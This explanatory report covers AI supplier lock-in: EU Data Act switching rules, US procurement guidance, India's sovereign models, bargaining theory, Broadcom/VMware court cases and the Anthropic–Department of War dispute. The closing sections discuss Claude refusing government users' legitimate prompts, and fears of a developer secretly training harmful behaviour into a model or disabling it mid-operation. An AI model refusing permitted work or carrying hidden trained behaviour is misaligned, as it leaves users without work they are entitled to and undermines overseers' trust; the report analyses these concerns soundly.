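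### The right to switch under the EU Data Act

The European Union has made some of these remedies legal rights. The switching rules in its Data Act have applied since 12 September 2025 to suppliers of "data processing services", which broadly means cloud services. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a supplier may require no more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to switch. A transition of up to 30 days follows, during which the supplier must keep the service running and provide reasonable help.

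If a 30-day transition is technically unfeasible, the supplier has 14 working days to explain why and propose a longer period of up to seven months. The customer may also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate. After the transition, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

The benefits office's notice and transition periods total about three months. Three people could finish the 156 days of work within that time, in a little over ten weeks. One programmer would need 31 weeks, so the office would have to use the right to extend.

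Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge for switching only what it directly costs them, and from that date they may charge nothing. The ban covers fees for moving data out, but not the ordinary price of the service or penalties for ending a contract early. It also doesn't affect the benefits office's $124,800, because that is the cost of its own staff's work. TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* quotes OVHcloud, a French cloud company, on the proprietary formats, specialised services and staff habits that will remain after the fees end. OVHcloud competes with the large American clouds and would gain if their customers could leave more easily, but the office's figures support its point.

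Suppliers may also still pass on the cost of moving data when a customer uses two services at once. This cost should be small for an office that sends text to two models. Rijo (2026), in *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*, reports that the Dutch competition regulator ACM has drafted 52 pages of guidance on the rules, with a 28-question checklist for contracts. Comments on the draft closed on 6 November.

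The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* of 29 October 2026 includes standard clauses on switching, termination and keeping the service running during a move. Suppliers don't have to accept them, but a small office no longer needs to pay a lawyer to draft an exit clause from scratch.

These rights help a customer that has decided to leave, but they do not oblige a supplier to keep a customer when the contract allows termination, or to continue offering an old model.

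### Whether the Data Act covers model APIs

The EU Data Act doesn't mention model APIs, and no court has settled whether it covers them. Its definition covers services that give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources" which they can start and stop quickly. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that an API for business customers fits this definition if they pay by the token and can increase their use at will, because they are in effect buying computing. The case is stronger for models on a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock.

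Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, thinks that ordinary consumer chatbots probably fall outside the rules. He relies on non-binding guidance from the European Commission, which gives music streaming as an example of an excluded service, since the customer wants music rather than computing. A developer could try to argue that its API is similar because customers want answers. That argument is weaker when customers can reserve capacity or deploy their own fine-tuned models.

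In *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026), NORDIA Law expects the rules to cover many AI services delivered through the cloud, but considers it unsettled whether they cover some others. It also reports that public buyers in the Nordic countries increasingly ask bidders for a credible exit route, including in Norway, where the Act does not yet apply. A benefits office can do the same and write the switching rights into its contract, so that those rights do not depend on whether the service meets the Act's definition.

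If the Act does apply, the office can export the data it put into the service and the data its use generated, except data protected by intellectual property rights or as trade secrets. Gauci writes that the Act provides no way to obtain model outputs as such. But the switching rules include output data in their definition of exportable data, so stored answers to the office's own questions are probably covered. The weights of a proprietary model are not covered, because a supplier does not have to hand over assets that are its intellectual property or trade secrets.

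The Act also requires less help with switching models than with switching basic infrastructure. A company that rents out plain servers must take reasonable steps so that the customer's system works comparably on the new supplier's servers. Suppliers of other services must provide open interfaces and export the data in a common, machine-readable format, but no supplier has to make a competitor's model answer like its own. Two exceptions may also affect AI projects. Suppliers of largely custom-built services are exempt from the ban on fees and the duty to help the customer's system work comparably elsewhere, but they must still provide open interfaces and export the data. None of the switching rules apply to versions provided for a limited time for testing.

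These rules could soon change because the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, in a package separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's duties. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would exempt custom-made services, other than infrastructure, from most of the switching rules if their contracts were signed before 12 September 2025. The member states' compromise text would extend similar relief to older contracts with small and medium-sized suppliers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. If the benefits office had hired a small software company in March 2025 to provide its assistant as a cloud service, the office could lose most of its switching rights until that contract expired.

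The compromise text would also explicitly allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. But it doesn't settle which services the Act covers, or whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early. Under one reading, the office could demand only its data and would still have to pay for the remaining months.

The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The proposed changes were therefore not yet law, so suppliers still had to follow the existing rules.

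### Lock-in rules for US federal agencies

On 3 April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money, told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to protect themselves against vendor lock-in when they buy AI. They can do this, for example, through contract terms on transferring knowledge, moving data and models to another supplier, and transparent prices. Under the memorandum, agencies should also secure rights to data and products from the work that continue after a contract ends.

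M-25-22 replaced a memorandum that the Biden administration issued in September 2024. It applies to purchases that agencies put out to tender from about the start of October 2025, and to older contracts renewed after that. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which issued M-25-22, added a memorandum on buying language models, but it deals with accuracy and ideological neutrality.

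The main difference is that the Data Act binds cloud suppliers, whether or not the customer asks, while M-25-22 binds the agency. If a federal benefits agency forgets to demand an export right, the memorandum does not create one against the supplier. A large agency may well get good terms because suppliers want its business, but a small one may find that the only suitable product comes with standard terms.

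M-25-22 deals with AI directly, so an agency can ask a contractor for the fine-tuned model, its documentation and training for the agency's staff without first establishing that the product is a cloud service. Wei and Shu note that federal guidance also recommends version control, a right to return to an earlier version and evaluating a new model before using it. They add that such terms don't solve the problem if the system's essential logic remains in one supplier's model. M-25-22 also exempts national security systems, so it would not cover much of the military work from which the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

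### Whether national programmes reduce dependence

Some governments want more than better contracts and are funding their own AI. Supporters of "sovereign AI" hope that domestic models and data centres will protect public services from foreign companies and governments. India's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, shows which dependences such spending can remove. Its budget is roughly 10,000 crore rupees (about $1.14 billion), according to Singh and Sengupta. It pays for shared computing and supports Indian developers, including Sarvam AI, which the government chose in April 2025 to build a national language model.

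In May 2025 Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages that it made by further training an open-weight model from Mistral, a French company. Mistral could not take back the weights, so an Indian ministry could keep using Sarvam-M whatever happened in France. But Sarvam still depended on Mistral for a better base model unless it learned to train one itself.

In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, that it had trained from scratch. The government had allotted it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for this work. India had largely removed its dependence on a foreign base model for these systems, but they needed far more computing power than Sarvam-M had. That computing relied on chips that an American company designs and a Taiwanese one manufactures, and on the CUDA software that runs on them.

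Singh and Sengupta offer a simple mathematical model for such choices. It scores a country's sovereignty as a weighted average of four capacities: data, computing, control over models, and the fit with local languages and values. Each capacity grows with spending but at a falling rate. Computing, for instance, equals 1 − e<sup>−ax</sup>, where x is the money spent and a measures how well the country uses it. If a is 1 for each billion dollars, the first billion raises the computing score from 0 to 0.63 and the second only to 0.86. Control over models also rises with the product of data and computing, so spending on only one of the two achieves less.

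The formula explains why a government might spread its budget, but its computing score does not reflect where the chips come from, which matters for India. A billion dollars of imported Nvidia chips raises the score as much as a billion dollars of equally useful domestic ones. The model includes foreign exposure separately, as a penalty for openness that does not depend on what the country bought. A country could therefore improve its sovereignty score while becoming more dependent on a single foreign chip designer.

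In their text, Singh and Sengupta do list chip design and cloud services for running models among India's remaining dependences. They also find that India lacks a coordinated way to manage models after release, including updating them and correcting biased answers. A new national model will eventually need a successor, and somebody will have to pay for it after the launch budget is spent. An Indian benefits office that uses Sarvam's API still depends on a supplier that can cancel its key or retire the model it uses.

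The programme nevertheless reduces one serious risk, because withholding chips puts pressure on India more slowly than cutting off an API. A foreign developer can stop answering requests within seconds, whereas chips already in Indian data centres would keep working if sales ended. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before the caps took effect. If they had taken effect, Sarvam could have kept running its existing models for years, but India might have struggled to get enough chips to train their successors.

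## What decides who gives way in a dispute

Suppose a ministry has bought the same assistant for forty benefits offices, and the supplier asks for more money halfway through the contract. If the ministry refuses, the supplier could stop the service. The ministry could stop paying or move its offices to a competitor. The outcome depends on leverage, which is the ability to make another party concede because refusing would harm it more than conceding.

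Leverage depends heavily on each side's outside option, meaning what it gets if negotiations fail. Cursor could play down OpenAI's notice because OpenAI's models served only about 5% of its customers. Leverage also depends on how long a party can hold out. Windsurf had little time to bargain because it had less than five days before it lost most of its direct Claude capacity. A party also has to be able to observe the other, since a developer can hardly enforce a usage policy if it can't see how customers use the model. Finally, the other side has to believe the threat. Cursor would have had less reason to believe a second deadline after OpenAI let its November one pass.

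### How an investment weakens the buyer

Before the ministry signed the contract, it could choose among several suppliers. Since then its offices have adapted their work to one supplier's model, and much of that effort would be worth little with another. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), describes how such investments turn competition among many bidders into a relationship with few alternatives, both during the contract and at renewal. The investment doesn't have to be planned, since caseworkers make part of it by learning how the assistant tends to respond.

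The supplier can now demand better terms than it could have got at the start. Economists call this hold-up. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain it with a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay the owner of the press $5,500 a day, which just covers the $4,000 cost of the press and the $1,500 cost of running it. Once the press is in place, the only other publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. The first publisher can say that business is bad and offer a little over $3,500, and the owner will be better off accepting. The owner then loses almost $2,000 a day that it was counting on. Without the second publisher, it could lose up to $3,000 a day, because its only alternative would be to move the press, which would then be worth the equivalent of $1,000 a day.

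The publisher is vulnerable too if it can't quickly find another press. The press's owner might invent a breakdown and ask for more than $5,500, and the publisher would struggle to prove in court that the excuse was false. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. A newspaper that misses a night has nothing to sell in the morning, but a book can wait for a printer in another city. Similarly, an interruption would matter more for an assistant that handles urgent housing cases than for one that sorts closed files for the archive.

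Hold-up wastes money even if nobody carries out a threat. A ministry that fears hold-up may pay for a reserve it would not otherwise need, or decide against fine-tuning that would have improved the assistant.

### An equal split, in millions of dollars

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash derived a formula for how two equally skilled bargainers would divide the gain from an agreement. In the simplest case, each gets what it would have had without the agreement, plus half of whatever the agreement adds. Let v be the system's value to the ministry, c the supplier's cost, and d and s the outside options of the ministry and the supplier. The price p is the one that maximises (v − p − d) × (p − c − s), the ministry's gain multiplied by the supplier's. It works out as:

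p = (v + c − d + s) / 2

Suppose the assistant is worth $10 million to the ministry over the rest of the contract and costs the supplier $3 million to provide. A competitor's assistant would be worth $9 million and cost $5 million to provide, and competition for new customers keeps its price at $5 million. Switching would cost the ministry another $3 million, mostly for rework and testing. If the ministry left, it would end up with $1 million (9 − 5 − 3) and the supplier with nothing.

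The ministry would pay anything up to 9 rather than leave, and the supplier would accept anything above 3. The formula puts the price in the middle, at 6. If switching cost nothing, the ministry would leave at any price above 6, and the price would be 4.5.

| | Switching costs 3 | Switching costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's outside option | 9 − 5 − 3 = 1 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Gain to share | 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 | 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 |
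| Price | 6 | 4.5 |
| What the ministry keeps | 4 | 5.5 |
| Supplier's profit | 3 | 1.5 |

The ministry stays with its supplier in both cases, so it never pays the switching cost. It still pays the supplier an extra 1.5, half of that cost, because both sides know that leaving would be expensive.

The outside option matters less in a model that the economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky published in 1986. The two sides exchange offers, and the split depends mainly on what each gets while they are still arguing. If neither gets anything until they agree, they share the whole gain of 7 equally, so the price is 6.5 and the ministry keeps 3.5. The ministry would get only 1 by leaving, so the supplier can ignore its threats to leave. With no switching cost, the ministry could get 4 elsewhere, and the supplier would have to lower the price to 6 to keep it. Switching costs therefore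 add only 0.5 to the price in this model. Real negotiations won't match these figures, but a customer whose alternative is much worse than the deal on offer is unlikely to gain much by threatening to leave.

### What the example leaves out

The figures hold only if the ministry could switch without a gap. If moving took ten weeks and the backlog of applications cost 1 million, the ministry's outside option would fall from 1 to 0 and the price under Nash's formula would rise to 6.5. Urgency can also work against the supplier, since a start-up that needs the ministry's next payment to cover salaries can't hold out for long.

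The example also assumes that both sides know all the numbers, which is rarely true. Suppose the ministry has quietly tested a second model, so that switching would cost only 1. Its outside option is now 3, but the supplier still believes it is 1 and insists on a price of 8. The ministry would keep 2 by staying and 3 by leaving, so it leaves, and the two lose a gain of 4 that they could have shared. The ministry would have done better to show the supplier its test results. With an API, the supplier may guess anyway that the ministry has an alternative when it sees requests fall.

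A supplier that exploits one customer may lose others. Klein and colleagues regard the loss of future business as a major reason why firms keep promises that would be expensive to enforce in court. This protection is weaker if the supplier earns most of its money from existing customers who can't easily leave. In November 2023, the chip and software company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one physical server do the work of many separate ones. Broadcom stopped selling permanent licences and separate support, and moved customers to subscriptions. HWSW's *Az amerikai T-Mobile is hátat fordítana a VMware-nek* reports price rises of 175–200% for many of them, and analyses in which almost half of VMware's customers planned to replace at least part of their VMware software. Customers who plan to leave in three years still pay in the meantime, and Broadcom could point to growing VMware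 revenue, according to CBINEWS's *T-Mobile因VMware软件与博通打官司* (2026).

Other customers can also make a supplier more stubborn. If it gives the ministry a discount, every other buyer may ask for one. The supplier can then have good reason to refuse even when the discounted deal would be profitable by itself, and the ministry may mistake the refusal for a bluff.

The formula also assumes that enough money can compensate anyone for anything. The Python Software Foundation gave up $1.5 million partly because it would not abandon its support for diversity, and the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic concerned uses of Claude that the company would not permit. Offering more money does little to settle such disputes. A party may also claim to be acting on principle to get better terms, and the other side often can't tell whether the claim is sincere until it tests it.

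### Leverage from a position in a network

A party that controls something many others depend on can have leverage even over people it has no contract with. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call it "weaponized interdependence" when governments use such a position. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes it as exploiting a place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

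Farrell and Newman argue that a few hubs end up handling most of a network's traffic, because new members tend to connect to whoever already has many connections and firms save money by routing business through one centre. Members then find it hard to leave unless many others leave with them. SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks send each other payment messages, became such a hub without any government planning it.

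A government with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for example, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the EU required it to. A government can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see every inmate. Knowing what the other side wants and how it plans to respond helps the government negotiate, even if the government never cuts anyone off.

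Farrell and Newman argue that a government can gain leverage from a hub on its territory only if it has laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States could collect large amounts of internet traffic from American companies, but it had no comparable means of making them cut other countries off. In finance, the United States and its allies could both collect information and cut countries off, as long as they agreed.

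The suspension of Fable 5 fits this account well. Anthropic was under American jurisdiction, and the Commerce Department already had an export licensing system, so one letter stopped a model that customers worldwide used through several clouds. The ability to observe is more widely spread in AI. A cloud company can see how a developer's sales are changing, and Nvidia may soon see which open models people download. Downloaded weights are much harder to use as a chokepoint. Farrell and Newman make a similar point about oil, which has too many sellers for any one of them to control the market.

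Critics warn that using such pressure drives others to build alternatives, and Farrell and Newman accept this. They report that China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips after the United States excluded the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from its supply chains. They also cite Drezner's earlier argument that the greatest danger to American financial power would be the defection of allies, who are better placed than China or Russia to set up a rival system. Europe's scoring of cloud providers and India's spending on its own models are partly responses to fear of such pressure.

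The warning is persuasive about the next ten years but much less so about the next ten weeks. An alternative to a hub is expensive and has few users at first, so countries usually put up with some pressure before they build one. The ministry faces a smaller version of this choice. If switching costs add 1.5 million to the price of every contract, the ministry could spend 2 million once to make its system easy to move and recover the money during the second contract. It would still pay the higher price until the work was finished.

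### Stopping a system and making someone support it

A host can shut down a machine on its own, but that power doesn't let it make other people do the maintenance a system needs for as long as anyone uses it. A supplier that can't switch off a customer's copy may still have considerable leverage if only its engineers can repair it.

VMware's customers had permanent licences, so their software kept running when Broadcom stopped selling support separately, but without support they would have had no more security fixes. AT&T (2024), in a complaint to a New York court, alleged that Broadcom would continue support only if AT&T also bought subscriptions and software it did not want. According to the complaint, these would have cost tens of millions of dollars more than support alone and might have required millions in changes to AT&T's network. The two companies settled on confidential terms before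 a court decided whether these claims were true.

An office that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is in a similar position if the contractor who maintains its application quits. It has even less leverage over a volunteer who maintains one of the application's libraries, because open-source licences usually include no promise of support and a court won't order a volunteer to fix a bug.

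### What courts, arbitrators and regulators can order

In American and English law, the usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, money to put the customer where it would have been if the supplier had kept its promise. Standard terms often cap damages at the past year's fees, so the ministry might recover far less than a stoppage cost it.

A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. A judge may grant a temporary one before trial, usually if the customer has a good case and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. T-Mobile's American business obtained a temporary injunction against Broadcom. T-Mobile ran VMware on at least 303,000 processor cores, and about a thousand applications depended on the software, according to Techzine's *T-Mobile USA wants to move away from VMware*. In August 2023 it had bought permanent licences, two years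 of support and an option on a third year. Broadcom refused to honour the option, arguing that the products no longer existed. The judge ordered Broadcom to provide support in return for $5.28 million, and made T-Mobile put up a $500,000 bond to compensate Broadcom if the order proved wrong.

T-Mobile had offered $20 million for two years of support so it could migrate more slowly. That is nearly twice the option's annual price, which suggests how much T-Mobile valued the extra time. Broadcom later asked for $24 million to support six products and said the work needed more than twenty employees. T-Mobile replied that it had made only two support calls in 2026. The court had a price to enforce because T-Mobile held an option, and a customer without one would have had a much weaker case.

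The Dutch roads and waterways agency, Rijkswaterstaat, had no such option, but a court in The Hague ordered Broadcom to provide it with updates, security fixes and technical support for up to two years while it moved away from VMware. The ruling came in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases, and the judge found that Broadcom had breached the duty of care that society expected of it. Techzine's *Court orders VMware to provide support to Dutch ministry* notes that the agency had not received the source code either, so it could not arrange its own support.

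According to ITdaily's *Court imposes penalty on Broadcom*, Rijkswaterstaat was to pay €1.76 million a year, and Broadcom would owe it €250,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €25 million. A week of refusal would therefore cost Broadcom about as much as the agency paid for a year, though the penalty would stop growing after 100 days. An order like this can make a supplier answer support calls and deliver patches, but a judge would find it much harder to check whether the supplier had assigned its best engineers. Similarly, a court could more easily supervise an order to keep an API key active than an order to maintain a model the developer wanted to retire.

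A contract can instead send disputes to arbitration, in which private judges decide and the parties agree in advance to accept the result. Klein and colleagues mention arbitration as a way to save on litigation and avoid writing a rule for every possible event. Arbitrators can often order a supplier to continue a service, and some arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator within days. If the supplier ignores the order, the customer still has to ask a court to enforce it.

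Regulators can fine a supplier, demand changes to its terms or block a purchase, but they seldom act quickly for a single customer. The Dutch government, for example, blocked the purchase of the cloud company Solvinity on public interest grounds. Solvinity asked a Rotterdam court to suspend the ban, and the court refused on 14 July 2026 because it saw no urgency, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition*. Competition authorities can sometimes order a company to change its behaviour while they investigate. The European Commission did this in 2019, in a case about Broadcom's chip contracts, for the first time in 18 years.

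An article in Network Law Review warns that a lasting obligation to deal with each other may deter firms from working together at all, since they could not withdraw if the arrangement became too costly. Hold-up theory, by contrast, predicts that customers will invest too little if suppliers can withdraw at will. The Dutch order is a reasonable compromise because it lasted two years at most and the supplier received payment. A duty to support an old product indefinitely would be harder to defend.

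### When the remedy comes too late

The British supermarket chain Tesco bought permanent VMware licences in 2021 and sued Broadcom in 2025 over support that it says its contract guarantees. HWSW reports that the court will hear the case in November 2027 at the earliest, so Tesco has begun a long and expensive migration without waiting for the result. Tesco may win damages, but by then it will probably have done much of the switching that continued support could have made unnecessary.

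Even T-Mobile's much faster remedy was short, because its injunction was due to expire with the option year on 3 August 2026. Licenseware's *VMware Exit Support Is a Priced Option, Not a Renewal* reports that an appeal court upheld the order on 14 April, with less than four months left.

Delay gives a supplier leverage even when the law is against it. Klein and colleagues point out that even a short interruption would cost a newspaper publisher so much that the owner of the printing press can credibly threaten to remove it from the publisher's building, although this would be illegal and a court might forbid it. An AI supplier can cause the same kind of harm within seconds by cancelling an access key.

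The prospect of going to court still affects bargaining. Williamson notes that it limits what each side can threaten. Suppose the ministry's supplier threatens to break the contract, and the ministry would have a 40% chance of recovering its switching cost of 3 million. On average, the ministry would gain 1.2 million and the supplier would lose the same amount. If each side also spent 0.2 million on lawyers, the ministry's outside option would rise from 1 million to 2 million and the supplier's would fall from 0 to −1.4 million. The price in Nash's formula would drop from 6 million to 4.8 million. The effect would be smaller if the ministry had to wait years for the money or couldn't afford the lawyers.

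Many customers never go to court. When Broadcom told the New York court that thousands of its 10,000 customers had moved to subscriptions, the judge suggested that some might not have wanted a court fight, or might have been small enough to move easily. Computer Weekly calls the Dutch ruling rare and no solution for most organisations.

A deployer can rely less on courts acting quickly if its contract requires the supplier to continue the service at the old price until a dispute is over. US federal contracts commonly include a duty to keep working during disputes. The supplier could still break the contract, but a judge asked for an urgent order would have a clear term to enforce. The ministry would probably have to pay something for the clause, and a large developer may refuse to sign it.

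## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

The US Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, has far more bargaining power than a benefits office. It can choose among developers, dictate contract terms and invoke national security laws. Anthropic had a model that the department's staff liked and a fast-growing business elsewhere, and it refused to allow two uses of Claude. The fullest account of the conflict is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

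### The contract and the two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first developer of leading models to deploy them on classified government networks.

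Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and strikes it without a person deciding.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department now insisted on a clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for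 autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

Michael had little room to compromise because Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered on 9 January 2026 that all of the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

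Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that it was too important to do without. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

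### The designations and the order to remove Claude

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies like the Department of War to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company that did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have required even a caterer on an army base that used Claude to plan its menus to stop using Claude or stop working for the army.

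The paperwork came afterwards, starting with a four-page memo on the risk that Michael wrote on Monday 2 March. The next day, Hegseth signed designations under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the military's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology that federal agencies buy. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and to extend the ban to contractors.

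Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed. The next day, 4 March, Michael told Amodei by email that he thought the two sides were "very close".

Civilian agencies acted quickly on the president's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, and the Treasury removed the company's models within a week.

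Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the 2018 Act sends challenges directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in Washington. In California, Lin blocked the president's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, pending a final decision. The D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might lose money it could never recover, but said a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war. The designation under the 2018 Act therefore stayed in force, although it was based on the same memo as the one Lin had blocked.

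### What Anthropic could control after deployment

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines. A customer of Anthropic's ordinary API could reasonably worry about this, but once Anthropic had supplied Claude Gov to the department or its main contractor, it could not access, alter or shut down the model. It also could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov's monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

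The two restrictions therefore existed only in the contract. If an analyst had told Claude Gov to search millions of Americans' messages, the model might have refused, but Anthropic would not have known about the request.

Changing the model meant training a new version to replace the old one, so Anthropic could not quietly alter it through a routine update. The cloud companies and the department tested each version with prompts that resembled real work, and the department decided when to deploy it. The department had much the same control over versions as an office with its own copy of the weights.

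The government gradually gave up its original argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers then told the court that real-time access was not the department's true concern. They still feared "model poisoning", that Anthropic might secretly train harmful behaviour into a future version.

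Lin answered that many software suppliers could attempt something similar, and that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss it. The first point is stronger, because tests won't reveal a behaviour that only untested prompts would trigger, and nobody can find it by reading the weights. The department was right to worry about that, but it had the same problem with every developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

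Refusals that a developer trains into a model stay in its weights after delivery. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency and its technology partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

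Still, the CDC could not remove the refusals itself and had to wait for Anthropic. A scientist preparing a report can usually wait, but for an officer who needs an answer in ten minutes, a refusal has the same effect as a shutdown, even though Anthropic did nothing to the deployed model.

### The California ruling

Lin ruled on 27 August, without a trial because the essential facts were undisputed. She found for Anthropic on nearly everything.

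Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Congress passed the law in 2010, when it feared that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military equipment. Lin concluded that the law covers covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms. Her reading fits the facts well. Anthropic spent three months arguing with the department about what the model should not do, and a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do that.

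The department had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only stated that none were available. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic.

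On the constitutional claims, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen as it used the negotiations for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No one had called Anthropic's restrictions a security risk in the two years they had been in place.

Hegseth's January order weakens that last point, because it had made any restriction unacceptable, even those the department had previously tolerated. Lin had a better argument. The government told her that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of what the contract said. If so, accepting the clause would not have removed the risk, yet Hegseth had offered on 24 February to drop the matter if Anthropic accepted it.

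She also found that the government should have told Anthropic of its concerns before acting. Anthropic could easily have explained that it had no way to shut down a deployed model. Anthropic lost on its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not argued the claim fully enough.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The 2018 Act is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three D.C. Circuit judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the designation on 25 September.

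The judges' argument depends on the word "manipulate". They took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes Anthropic's later petition. Under this definition, manipulation requires no bad intent, and Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas therefore called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but considered its reasons irrelevant.

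The wording gives the majority some support, because Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often interpret a general word in light of the specific words before it. For example, most people would not apply a sign that forbids scratching, denting or otherwise altering the paintings to the museum's restorers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

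The majority's definition would also cover practically every developer, since a model that refuses to help with nerve gas has been "manipulated" in this sense, whoever trained it. The Act still requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and to rule out less intrusive measures, but the court accepted his findings here, so these requirements may do little to restrain future secretaries.

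The majority also relied on Claude's restrictions having stopped government users' tasks "on more than one occasion", and on a dispute over whether the contract permitted the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with one of the department's software suppliers. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. A cautious commander might still worry that Anthropic would object to a future operation.

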